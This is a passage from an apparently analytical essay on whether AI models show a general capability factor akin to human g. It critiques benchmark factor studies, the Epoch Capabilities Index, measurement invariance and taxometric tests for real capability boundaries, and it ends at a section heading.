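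In a network model, a single total is a summary, not a cause. The 2024 paper by Kan and colleagues compares it to "general health", which sums up many observations but does not produce any symptoms. The total can still be useful, since *g* predicts education, income and health whatever its nature. But nobody can raise or restrain it directly. A change has to start in a particular ability, and how far it spreads depends on that ability's links to others. If working memory supports many other skills, an improvement there matters more than one in a skill that supports nothing else, even when both add the same amount to the total. Someone using a network model would therefore keep the profile of separate abilities and watch the most influential ones.

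A network model has no built-in tiers either. In the mutualism model, abilities grow smoothly to an equilibrium, although some other network models can jump between states under particular conditions.

Hierarchical and network models both support much of the CHC classification. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* acknowledges that common-cause factor models helped produce the classification, but its categories do not depend on *g* being real. When Schmank and colleagues drew their Hungarian network without any factors, working memory, processing speed and acquired knowledge still appeared as distinct clusters, while fluid reasoning and visual-spatial ability partly merged. A scheme such as *A Definition of AGI* can therefore use the broad abilities as a checklist of what to test without deciding whether *g* is real. Treating the sum of their scores as a measure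 of a single underlying ability requires a further argument, which for AI systems must be based on the scores of AI models.

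## Checking whether the human structure holds for AI models

The general factor, *g*, comes from people's test scores. To look for something similar in machines, researchers treat AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the subtests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The scores go in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and the calculations are the same as for people. If models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in law and programming, the scores form a positive manifold.

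Scores on different benchmarks nearly always correlate positively across AI models, which gives some support to ranking models by an overall score. This doesn't show that models have the broad abilities of CHC theory, or that a test measures the same thing in a model as in a person. The evidence on both points is mostly unfavorable.

### The general factor in benchmark scores

Ryan Burnell, who later led DeepMind's work on the ten faculties, published an early study of this kind with three colleagues in 2023. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* covered 29 models and 27 tasks and found three factors, which the team called reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. Later studies with more models have mostly found one dominant factor.

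In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) tried to reproduce the CHC hierarchy using scores they downloaded in March 2024. They picked 12 tests to represent four broad abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. Across 591 models, every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

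The planned hierarchy failed, though. The software estimated negative variances for two of the broad abilities, which suggests that the structure was wrong, because a variance can't be negative. Ilić and Gignac switched to a bifactor model with a general factor and one group factor that combined reading and knowledge. They also had to let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what the factors explained. In this model, the general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people.

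The choice of tests probably inflated that figure. Nine of the 12 took their questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The three knowledge scores correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were close to one test counted three times. Many of the tests were also very long, which left little random error to weaken the correlations. The average correlation among the shorter tests was 0.63. The battery had no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed.

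Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word "intelligence". Gignac had argued earlier that intelligence is the capacity to complete new tasks, and that language models may instead show achievement, meaning what they have already learned. The 12 tests can't distinguish between the two. Two of the three "fluid reasoning" tests were arithmetic, and the third asked for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, so training data may have included plenty of similar material. The distinction matters for a tier scheme because a general factor of achievement would support predictions about similar exams, but not about unfamiliar problems.

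In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on 10 newer benchmarks from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. They chose the number of factors using parallel analysis, which keeps only factors stronger than those that chance would produce in random tables of the same size. Only one factor met this standard. It accounted for 75 percent of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

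Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. More than half of the cells in that table are empty, so the main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on all five of the best-reported benchmarks:

- MMLU;
- GSM8K, which contains grade-school arithmetic problems;
- MATH, which contains competition problems;
- HumanEval, which contains short programming tasks;
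- GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions.

Krakauer measures generality by how much of the total variation in test scores the first principal component captures, and that share was 90 percent. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of this variation as possible.

This share is higher than a factor's would be, because a component also picks up some of the variation specific to each test. If five tests all correlate at 0.71, a single factor accounts for 71 percent of their variation, but the first component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.71)/5, or 77 percent. The percentages in the table below therefore aren't strictly comparable. The table also includes a set of creativity tests from *AGC-Bench* (2026) and a battery of 13 tasks from human psychology from *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

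| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation | Type of share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 academic and language tests | 66% | General factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% | General factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% | First component |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 82% | First component |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 psychological tasks | 39% | First component |

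The battery that most resembles a human one gives the lowest share. Benchmarks that developers use to advertise their models give much higher shares, so part of the apparent generality of AI models may come from similarities among benchmarks. The positive manifold also does not always hold. In *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of several cognitive functions, correlations between functions range from −0.70 to 0.91, and three functions correlate negatively with most of the others.

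### The claim that generality is declining

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI peaked in 2023 and early 2024 and has weakened since, as developers moved from simply building larger models to more specialized designs. The main evidence comes from repeating the analysis separately for models from four periods, using the four benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
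|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The 64 percent rests on four models, and Krakauer acknowledges that it is only descriptive. It is close to what noise would give, since with only four models the first component would average roughly 60 percent even if the benchmarks were unrelated. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models to remove any real relation between the four benchmarks, the first component still reached 64 percent about one time in twenty.

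The paper also points to a second component in this period, with an eigenvalue of 1.88. An eigenvalue measures how much of the variance a component explains, in units of one test's variance, and a common rule of thumb keeps any component with a value above 1. But the eigenvalues of four standardized tests must add up to 4, and a first component of 64 percent accounts for 2.56, which leaves only 1.44 for the others. The reported figure seems to include a scaling factor of 4/3, and without it the second eigenvalue is about 1.4. Random data for four models would typically also produce a second eigenvalue above 1. Krakauer's own parallel analyses did not support a second component in any group large enough to test.

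The remaining fall, between the two middle periods, was from 92 to 77 percent on all five benchmarks, with seven models in each period. These shares imply average correlations of about 0.89 and 0.72. For a single pair of benchmarks, a difference of that size between two groups of seven is less than one standard error. An average over ten pairs is only slightly more reliable, because all ten correlations come from the same few models.

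A narrower range of ability could also produce the fall by itself. Suppose each score is the sum of a general part, which varies between models with a standard deviation of 3, and an independent part specific to the benchmark, with a standard deviation of 1. The variances are then 9 and 1, so two benchmarks correlate at 9/(9 + 1), or 0.90. If the standard deviation of general ability is half as large in the next group of models, its variance is 2.25 and the correlation falls to 2.25/(2.25 + 1), or 0.69. The share of variance explained by the first component of five such benchmarks drops from 92 to 75 percent, even though the structure of ability hasn't changed.

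Krakauer replies to a related worry by noting that models released within six months of one another show almost no time trend. But the earlier period lasted 13 months, long enough for considerable progress, so its models may well have differed more in general ability. Average scores also rose from 59 to 80 percent between the periods, and scores near the ceiling have less room to differ. The paper doesn't compare the spread of general ability in the two periods' models, so readers can't separate these explanations.

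Other results in the same paper suggest that the general factor is stable. When Krakauer added models to the four-benchmark analysis one at a time in order of release, the first component stayed above 90 percent of the variance and ended at 93 percent. In the five-benchmark analysis, adding DeepSeek V3 rotated the general factor by only 6.4 degrees, which left the weights almost identical, although Krakauer emphasizes the change as a "great rotation". Dropping DeepSeek V3 from the full set moves the factor nearly as far.

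Krakauer's most informative analysis may be the one that removes the time trend. It predicts each score from the model's release date and keeps only the amount by which the model beat or missed the prediction. All ten correlations remained positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component accounted for 77 percent of the variance. The positive manifold therefore isn't due only to newer models being better at everything. But the result doesn't establish a single underlying ability, because developers often release small and large models at about the same time, and the larger ones tend to do better on all the tests.

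#### Why removing the first component creates negative correlations

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. The subtraction makes the average come out close to −0.25, whatever the models can do. Krakauer nevertheless interprets the result as suppression, in which general ability hides trade-offs between specialized ones, and concludes that "Knowledge trades off against code".

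The reason is that the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, between 0.44 and 0.46. With exactly equal weights, removing the component is the same as subtracting each model's own average from its scores. For a model with standardized scores z_1 to z_K on K benchmarks, the remainder on benchmark j is

e_j = z_j − (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_K)/K

These remainders always add up to zero for every model, so their sum has no variance. The variance of a sum equals the variances of its parts plus all the covariances between them. If each remainder has variance s² and the average correlation between them is r, then

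0 = K s² + K(K − 1) r s²

r = −1/(K − 1)

Subtracting each model's average from its scores on five benchmarks leaves remainders that correlate at −1/4 on average. The problem is easiest to see with two benchmarks. A model that is above its own average on one must be below it on the other by the same amount, so the remainders correlate at exactly −1.

The negative average is therefore not evidence of suppression, because a population with one general factor and no trade-offs would produce an average of −0.25. In the four-benchmark analysis, such a population would produce −0.33, so it is also unsurprising that several negative correlations persisted from one period to the next.

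Individual pairs can still be informative if their correlations are far from −0.25. The remaining correlation was 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond, 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval, and −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. This suggests that difficult reasoning and routine execution are partly separate skills. But these correlations come from just 19 models and concern only the 10 percent of the variation that the first component leaves unexplained. When Krakauer removed only the time trend, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.47. Models that scored higher on one than their release date would predict tended to do so on the other too, which is evidence against a trade-off between them.

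### Why AI models are an unusual population

Psychologists usually test people who grew up separately and were not designed to pass the test. AI developers train different models on overlapping internet text, copy one another's methods, and choose what to improve partly from benchmark results. Any of these practices could make scores rise together even if no common ability inside the models causes it.

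Many models are also closely related. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analyzed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. Many of the entries were modified, merged or compressed versions of a small number of originals. Counting fifty variants of one model as fifty independent models makes the results look more precise than they are, and the results then mostly describe the popular families. Ilić and Gignac discarded 85 percent of their original 3,862 models for this reason. Their results were much the same in two larger samples that kept more of the variants, so near-copies don't seem to explain the general factor.

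Model size explains more of the manifold. A language model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The general factor correlated with size at 0.54 in Ilić and Gignac's sample. In Hou and colleagues' psychological tasks, the first component correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between 19 difficult reasoning and language tasks. The average fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, so size is only one source of the manifold.

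Kearns argues that ordinary factor analysis confounds model size with ability, and proposes a statistical model that includes size explicitly. Ordinary analysis gives a dominant factor that accounts for 72 percent of the shared variation, while the proposed model gives three factors that account for 41, 36 and 14 percent. However, the proposed model also applies a logit transformation to the scores, which stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent. Applying that transformation without adjusting for size gives 41, 37 and 14 percent. The change of scale therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, so the amount of generality an analyst finds depends partly on whether a gain from 90 to 95 percent counts the same as one from 50 to 55.

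Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures, using answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. They judged each structure by its RMSEA (lower is better) and by how well it distinguished correct from incorrect answers among those they had held back (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| Structure | RMSEA | Prediction of held-back answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
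| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Higher-order | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated abilities, no general factor | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated group factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor structure because it combined good fit with good prediction, but the higher-order structure did almost as well. Human studies give another reason for caution, since bifactor models regularly beat higher-order ones even when a network produced the data. Hardy and colleagues did not include a network among the six structures they compared. A benchmark's name is also a poor guide to the ability it measures, because the more flexible structures could still fit well when the team assigned questions to benchmarks at random, and every structure underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks were related.

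Even a perfect factor model of these scores would describe differences between AI models, not how any one of them works. If an office has bought computers over ten years, the newer ones will tend to have faster processors and larger disks, so speed and storage will correlate strongly across the office. Yet putting a larger disk in one of the computers won't make its processor faster. Similarly, a general factor could arise because some developers have more money, data and computing power than others and use them to improve every skill at once.

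A general factor can still help predict scores, since a model that resembles earlier ones will probably have a similar pattern of results. The prediction is least reliable when a developer uses a new method that improves some skills but not others, which is also when a regulator would most want an accurate prediction.

### Whether human tests keep their meaning

To place a model at, say, the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a test has to work the same way for both. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance, and they check it in steps. In a factor model, the expected score on a test is

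expected score = ν + λ × ability

where λ is the loading and ν, the intercept, is the score of someone whose ability is zero on the chosen scale. Each step requires more of the test to match across the two groups.

| Step | What must match in people and AI models | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tests belong to which ability | Using the same names for the abilities |
| Metric | The loadings, λ | Comparing how abilities relate to other things |
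| Scalar | The intercepts, ν, as well | Comparing average levels of ability |
| Strict | The amount of random error as well | Treating the scores as equally precise |

Suppose an arithmetic test has a loading of 10 in both groups, but the intercept is 50 for people and 70 for models, because the models saw many similar questions in training. A model would then score 20 points higher than a person of equal ability, and its percentile against human norms would be much too high. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore treats direct comparisons as uninterpretable until researchers have shown scalar invariance, or its equivalent for answers on a rating scale.

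Most formal checks on language models have used personality questionnaires, and the models have failed these checks badly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study that gave three models a standard questionnaire for five personality traits. The models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, and their answers did not form the five expected groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) also reports a failure of invariance on a personality test, and argues that researchers should not interpret models' scores on human tests as they would a person's without first checking for invariance.

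Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models on questionnaires and tasks about personality and risk. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values, gives the main figures. In people, scores on statements that express a trait correlate negatively with scores on statements that express its opposite, as they should (−0.69 to −0.82). In models, the correlation is positive (0.61 to 0.81). Habits of responding, such as agreeing with everything, account for 81 to 90 percent of the variation in models' answers, compared with 9 to 16 percent in people's.

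Apparent factors can be misleading. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found that one component accounts for 47 percent of the differences among 50 models across 45 human questionnaires. In people, a component that large would look like a major psychological trait, but in models it could largely be a response habit. Ability tests are less exposed to this problem because they have correct answers, but response habits can still affect them. In one task used by Hou and colleagues, models sorted strings of letters and bet one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always placed the same bet, and follow-up tests suggested that this mostly reflected a preference for a particular label.

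#### Evidence from ability tests

Ilić and Gignac's planned hierarchy failed because their tests did not form the four ability groups they expected from CHC theory. This is already a bad sign at the configural step, but the tests were makeshift measures of those abilities, so the tests may be the problem.

Hou and colleagues took tasks psychologists designed to measure particular abilities and sorted them into five groups, including working memory, cognitive control and episodic memory. In a sample of 345 people who had taken five of the tasks, correlations were 0.16 higher on average within groups than between them. In the models, they were 0.02 lower within groups. The uncertainty around that comparison includes no difference, so it doesn't prove that the structures differ. The team also tested whether a model's scores on the other tasks in a group helped predict its score on a given task,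 beyond what its general performance predicted. The psychological groupings gave no reliable improvement, and about 15 percent of all possible groupings did at least as well.

The problem is clearer in single tasks. In a word-learning test, people recall about 7 of 16 words after the first reading and about 1.5 more with each repetition. The models recalled 13.5 words the first time and did not improve. The list remained in the text available to them, so the test measured copying more than memory. In another test, the models were far more accurate than people at repeating nine digits in order (75 percent against 33 percent), but much less accurate at reversing three digits (61 percent against 96 percent). A single percentile for "digit span" could not describe both results.

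Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar reversal with matrix puzzles, a classic test of fluid reasoning in which people complete a grid of patterns. Models did better when the patterns were text than when they were images. People scored about 81 percent on images and 43 to 44 percent on text, although the text figures come from groups of nine people and the image figure from an earlier study. If the easier version for one group is the harder version for the other, the intercepts can't match. The models' scores on the image puzzles also barely correlated with their average on standard benchmarks (0.09), whereas in people such puzzles are among the better indicators of *g*. The correlation is based on only a few models.

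The mismatch may be shrinking in the strongest systems. Haznitrama and colleagues compared which test conditions were hard for each model and each person. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the human pattern about as well as one person matched another, with rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.79. The other eight models had correlations near zero or negative. Hou and colleagues tested smaller models and found that results did not consistently move closer to human results as size increased. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) likewise reports that the match between which questions are hard for models and which are hard for people varies widely from test to test, and is sometimes closer for smaller models than for larger ones.

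None of these ability studies ran the full sequence of invariance tests, but they show enough differences that a human percentile for an AI model needs to be justified separately for each test. The name of a broad ability may also refer to different skills in people and machines.

### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

An overall score for AI models doesn't have to borrow its structure from people. **Item response theory** (IRT) places test-takers and questions on the same scale, using only the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its three-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is

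P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The test-taker's ability is θ (theta). As *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) explains, each question has a difficulty b, a discrimination a and a guessing floor c, which is 1/k for a multiple-choice question with k options and zero for an open one. On an open question, a test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 percent with a discrimination of 1 and 88 percent with a discrimination of 2. Higher discrimination therefore separates people or models on either side of the question's difficulty more sharply.

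The research group Epoch AI applies this idea to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anson Ho and colleagues introduced in 2025. The formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's overall capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b measures how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The fitting procedure estimates these values together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Two models' capability estimates can be compared even if the models didn't take the same benchmarks, as long as results from other models connect those benchmarks.

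Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and α is 0.1. The expected score is 27 percent for a model with a capability of 130 and 73 percent for one with a capability of 150. If α were 0.3, the expected scores would be 5 and 95 percent. The same 20-point gain in capability could look gradual on one benchmark and abrupt on another.

Only differences between capabilities enter the formula, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The scores look like IQ scores but are unrelated to the human distribution. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts the index with the evaluator METR's measure, which expresses ability as task length. The index can combine many more benchmarks, but its values are harder to interpret.

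#### The assumption of one dimension

The formula gives each model a single capability value, C_m, so two models with the same value should get the same score on every benchmark, apart from random error. If one excels at programming and the other at mathematics, the index averages away the difference. The formula also assumes that a benchmark is equally difficult for every model. If a developer has trained a model on questions very similar to the benchmark's, the benchmark is easier for that model, and the formula overestimates its capability.

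Rankings based on the index are fairly robust to the choice of data. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler IRT model, with only ability and difficulty parameters, to a separate collection of results. Its ranking of 74 models had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's, and the correlations for programming and mathematics were almost the same. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the index with one built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions.

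This kind of agreement shows that the indexes capture a similar overall trend. It can't rule out a second dimension, because two averages may agree closely even when the profiles beneath them differ. Factor studies test the assumption more directly, and they disagree. Haznitrama and colleagues needed one factor for 10 benchmarks, Hou and colleagues needed two for 13 psychological tasks, and parallel analysis suggested five for Kearns's 19 tasks. The second factor in Hou and colleagues' study was unstable when they resampled the model families, and it didn't reliably improve predictions of scores.

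One dimension is therefore a reasonable approximation for ranking models that differ a lot, but it is much less reliable for deciding whether a particular model can do a particular dangerous thing. Like an IQ scale, the index is continuous, so a tier that began at 150 would start at GPT-5 only because Epoch AI set GPT-5's score at 150.

### What training one skill does to others

Training could help distinguish factor models from network models for AI systems too, because only network models predict that a lasting gain in one specific ability will spread to others.

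Leaderboards offer some indirect evidence. Hardy and colleagues estimated how different kinds of later training relate to each ability, controlling for model size and submitter. Models set up for chat, which have usually been trained to follow instructions, did much better on the part of an instruction-following benchmark that general ability doesn't explain (estimated effect 1.82). They did worse on the corresponding part of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about long stories (−1.03), and slightly worse on the general factor (−0.22). The MuSR estimate varied a lot between repetitions of the analysis.

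Hardy and colleagues suggest that teaching a model to follow instructions may impair more flexible reasoning. If so, neither a simple general factor nor a network of abilities that only help one another would fully describe how the abilities are related. But developers choose which models to train and how, so the models that received this training may have differed from the others from the start. The estimates also cover only what remains after the analysis removes general ability, so a low estimate for MuSR doesn't necessarily mean that the model's actual score fell.

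Larger models scored much higher on the general factor, and this relationship was very stable. Size was also clearly related to the part of MMLU-Pro scores that the general factor didn't explain, but not to that part of any other test. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam and relies heavily on knowledge. But making a model larger changes many things about its training at once, so these results can't show whether one skill helps another.

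Researchers can run a much cleaner experiment on AI models than psychologists can run on people. They can make identical copies of a model, train each copy on a different skill, and test every copy on all the skills. One copy should receive the same amount of training on unrelated material, because further training can damage existing skills. Without that comparison, a small benefit from transfer and a small loss from further training might cancel out and look like no transfer.

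The pattern of gains would matter more than whether gains spread. If training in programming raised a general ability, other skills should improve roughly in proportion to their loadings on the general factor. In a network, they should improve according to their links with programming, and a skill with a high general loading but no link to programming should barely change. The answer would affect how much a developer has to retest after training a model in one area. Under a network, the developer would need to start with the skills most closely linked to the trained one, even if the model's overall score had hardly changed.

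## Testing whether a boundary marks a real break

Testing for a break in an ability requires methods that allow for either a break or continuity. Factor analysis assumes smoothly varying factors, and the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a smooth curve, so neither could reveal a break. A continuous scale therefore doesn't prove that the ability behind it is continuous. The claim being tested must also be precise, because people use "discontinuity" for several different things.

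### Four kinds of discontinuity

| Claim | What it means | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A gap between kinds of system | Systems fall into distinct groups, with few in between | Look for separate groups in a representative sample, and for different causes behind them |
| A jump in ability | A small change in training, size or experience produces a large change in what a system can do | Measure the ability on a continuous scale at closely spaced points, then repeat with other tests and other training runs |
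| A jump in a test score | The score rises abruptly, whatever the ability does | Rescore the same answers with partial credit, or use the probability the model gave to the right answer |
| A jump in consequences | A small gain in ability produces a large change in benefit or harm | Measure outcomes in the world at different levels of ability |

A gap between groups, a sudden change in development and a sudden change in consequences can each occur without the others. There is a wide gap in weight between adult house cats and adult tigers, but every tiger grows gradually from a cub. A student whose exam mark rises from 49 to 51 may gain entry to a profession after learning almost nothing new. A gap in capability between AI models may exist only because a developer trained a small model and a large one and saw no market for a medium one.

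The turning point that Krakauer sees in 2024 and the 2026 break in OpenAI's trend for pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts text) both concern the course of progress over time. Neither would show that a particular ability had jumped.

### How taxometric methods tell categories from continua

Psychologists call a category with a real boundary a **taxon**. *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis* explains that when a category has no such boundary, a diagnosis needs a threshold set by convention. Because a table of correlations can't show whether a boundary is real, the psychologist Paul Meehl and his co-workers developed taxometric methods, which examine parts of the sample separately.

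One method, MAXCOV, needs three measures of the same condition. The analyst sorts people by the first measure, divides them into slices, and calculates the covariance of the other two measures within each slice. If the condition is a category, the lowest slice contains almost nobody who has it and the highest slice contains almost nobody who doesn't. A slice in the middle mixes the two groups. If the measures are unrelated within each group, their covariance in a slice is

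covariance = p(1 − p) × d_1 × d_2

where p is the share of people in the slice who belong to the category, and d_1 and d_2 are the differences between the two groups' averages. If both differences are 2, the covariance is 1.0 in an evenly mixed slice but only 0.36 in a slice where 10 or 90 percent belong to the category. A peak in the middle therefore suggests a category. On a continuum, the covariance stays roughly the same from slice to slice.

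In another method, MAMBAC, the analyst sorts people by one measure, cuts the sample at every possible point, and compares the averages on a second measure above and below each cut. If there are two real groups of similar size, the difference is largest near the boundary, whereas on a continuum it is smallest in the middle and grows toward both ends.

Researchers used to judge these curves by eye. Since 2007 most have used the comparison curve fit index (CCFI). They simulate continuous and categorical data that resemble the real data in other respects, and measure how far the real curve is from each simulated one:

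CCFI = D/(D + C)

D is the distance from the continuous simulation, and C is the distance from the categorical one. A result below 0.45 favors a continuum, a result above 0.55 favors a category, and anything between is ambiguous. In one set of simulations, averaging the index across several methods identified the true structure 99.4 percent of the time.

*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) combined 317 findings that used this index, most of them about personality and mental disorders. The average index value was 0.40, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.42. About 76 percent of the findings favored a continuum, 17 percent favored a category, and the rest were ambiguous. None of the 17 subject areas clearly supported categories. A few individual conditions, such as problem gambling and autism, remained plausible candidates for categories, but most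 had only one independent replication.

Studies that didn't use the index favored categories 58 percent of the time, which Haslam and colleagues attribute largely to bias in the older methods. They also considered whether the newer studies were missing rare categories. If so, studies with larger samples or patient samples should have favored categories more often, and neither did.

#### How sampling can create a false category

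Latent class analysis and related mixture models describe a sample as a blend of one or more groups, and the analyst usually chooses the number of groups with the lowest BIC. These models are convenient but can easily give misleading results, because a skewed continuum can look like two overlapping bell curves, and so can a sample assembled from two sources.

Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026), in *Categories or dimensions?*, demonstrated the sampling problem with simulated data. They generated a smoothly varying trait with three good measures of it, and gave a diagnosis to everyone in the top 1 percent. They then combined 1,000 people from the general population with 1,000 diagnosed people, as many clinical studies do. Across 1,000 repetitions, the median CCFI was 0.88 and it never fell below 0.80. Mixture modeling also consistently selected two groups. When they drew all 2,000 people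 from the general population instead, the median CCFI fell to 0.47 and mixture modeling selected one group.

The same pattern appeared in their review of 14 studies of autism, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), language impairment and dyslexia. Sixty-five percent of the analyses that had evidently or probably merged samples in this way gave categorical results, compared with 15 percent of the others. Every study that treated autism as a category had used at least some merged samples, so autism is a weaker candidate for a real category than it seemed in 2020.

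A dataset of AI models can easily have this flaw. If a researcher compares the leading companies' flagship models with models small enough to run on a laptop, and nothing in between, the scores will form two clusters whatever the full range looks like. Variants of one popular model also form a cluster by themselves, because they are near-copies. A convincing test would need independently developed models from across the whole range, and there may not be enough of them. By comparison, the median sample in Toffalini and colleagues' review was 600 people.

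### A real group among very low IQ scores

Taxometric research provides little evidence about intelligence itself. Intelligence was not one of the 17 areas Haslam and colleagues covered, and Toffalini and colleagues found no taxometric study of intellectual disability. The best evidence for a distinct group on the IQ scale comes from medicine and from studies of families.

If scores followed a bell curve exactly, about 7 people in a million would have an IQ below 35. *The origins of intellectual disability* (Plomin, 2022) discusses a Swedish study of more than four million people in which 0.9 percent had a diagnosis of intellectual disability. About a tenth of those cases were severe or profound, which corresponds roughly to an IQ below 35. That is about 900 people per million, more than a hundred times what the bell curve predicts.

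An excess of low scores suggests that some have causes other than ordinary variation, which researchers can check by testing siblings. If a person's low score comes from the many genes and family circumstances that affect everyone's IQ, their siblings should share some of those causes and score below average too. If it comes from a new mutation or an injury at birth, their siblings should be unaffected.

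*Discontinuity in the genetic and environmental causes of the intellectual disability spectrum* (Reichenberg, Cederlöf and colleagues, 2016) applied this test to more than a million sibling pairs, using IQ scores from military conscription in Sweden and Israel. The scores run from 1 to 9, and the Swedish average was 5.10. Swedes in the lowest 3 percent scored 1, and their brothers averaged 3.31. The brothers therefore shared (5.10 − 3.31)/(5.10 − 1), or about 44 percent, of the gap below the average. The brothers of people with severe intellectual disability averaged 5.17, so they shared none of the gap.

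The Israeli data are less clear-cut. Siblings of people with severide disability averaged 4.90, against 5.49 for the population. With 297 pairs, that difference is about five standard errors, although Reichenberg and colleagues describe the two groups as indistinguishable. It is still much smaller than the gap for siblings of people with mild disability, who averaged 3.36.

Genetic data also blur the boundary between mild and severe intellectual disability. In *Evidence for the additivity of rare and common variant burden*, Urpa, Kurki and colleagues (2024) studied 1,096 Finnish patients, half of them with mild disability. Rare, damaging variants were more common in severe cases, but mild cases had an excess of them too. Common variants associated with lower cognitive performance were equally frequent in mild and severe cases, and the effects of both types added up. Hodapp (2021) describes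 an older classification that separated people with a clear organic cause from those without one. The first group often had IQs below 50 and the second mostly scored between 50 and 70, but no single score divides them.

There is a real group at the bottom of the IQ scale, but the evidence for it comes from the causes of its members' low scores, and an IQ cutoff would identify those members only approximately. The equivalent evidence for AI would be that the models above a boundary were developed differently, such as with a training method that no model below it had used. If they had only received more data and computing power, a gap in scores would be weak evidence that they were a different kind of model.

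### Sudden transitions in childhood

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget proposed that children's thinking develops in stages. In one of his best-known tasks, an adult pours water from a wide glass into a narrow one, where it rises higher. Younger children say there is now more water, while older children know that the amount is unchanged. Piaget took this change as one sign of a general reorganization of thought.

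In 1992 Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar used catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden change in smoothly driven systems, to turn Piaget's idea into something researchers could test. They argued that a real transition should leave several signs:

- scores cluster near the bottom and the top, with few in between;
- an individual child's scores rise in a spurt;
- the child's answers become more variable around the time of the change.

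Another sign is **hysteresis**, which means that the point where performance changes depends on whether the task is getting easier or harder. If an experimenter gradually makes a task easier until a child succeeds, then makes it harder again, the child keeps succeeding at a difficulty where they previously failed.

The first sign is the easiest to check but is the weakest evidence by itself, since a badly designed test or a merged sample could also produce two clusters. Signs found by tracking the same child over time are more convincing. An average over many children can hide a jump, because children who change suddenly at different ages produce a smooth group curve.

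Van der Maas and colleagues regard Piaget's tasks as prime examples of sudden change, but expect abilities such as arithmetic to develop gradually. They attribute the difference to misconceptions. A child who believes that a higher water level means more water chooses the wrong answer nearly every time, whereas guessing between two answers would get half of them right. When the child understands the principle, all those wrong answers become right together. The researchers also predict that change will look more sudden when a psychologist tests a child individually, and more gradual under poor testing conditions. Even if they are right, the jumps occur in particular concepts, so they offer little support for dividing general ability into levels.

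### When a network can jump

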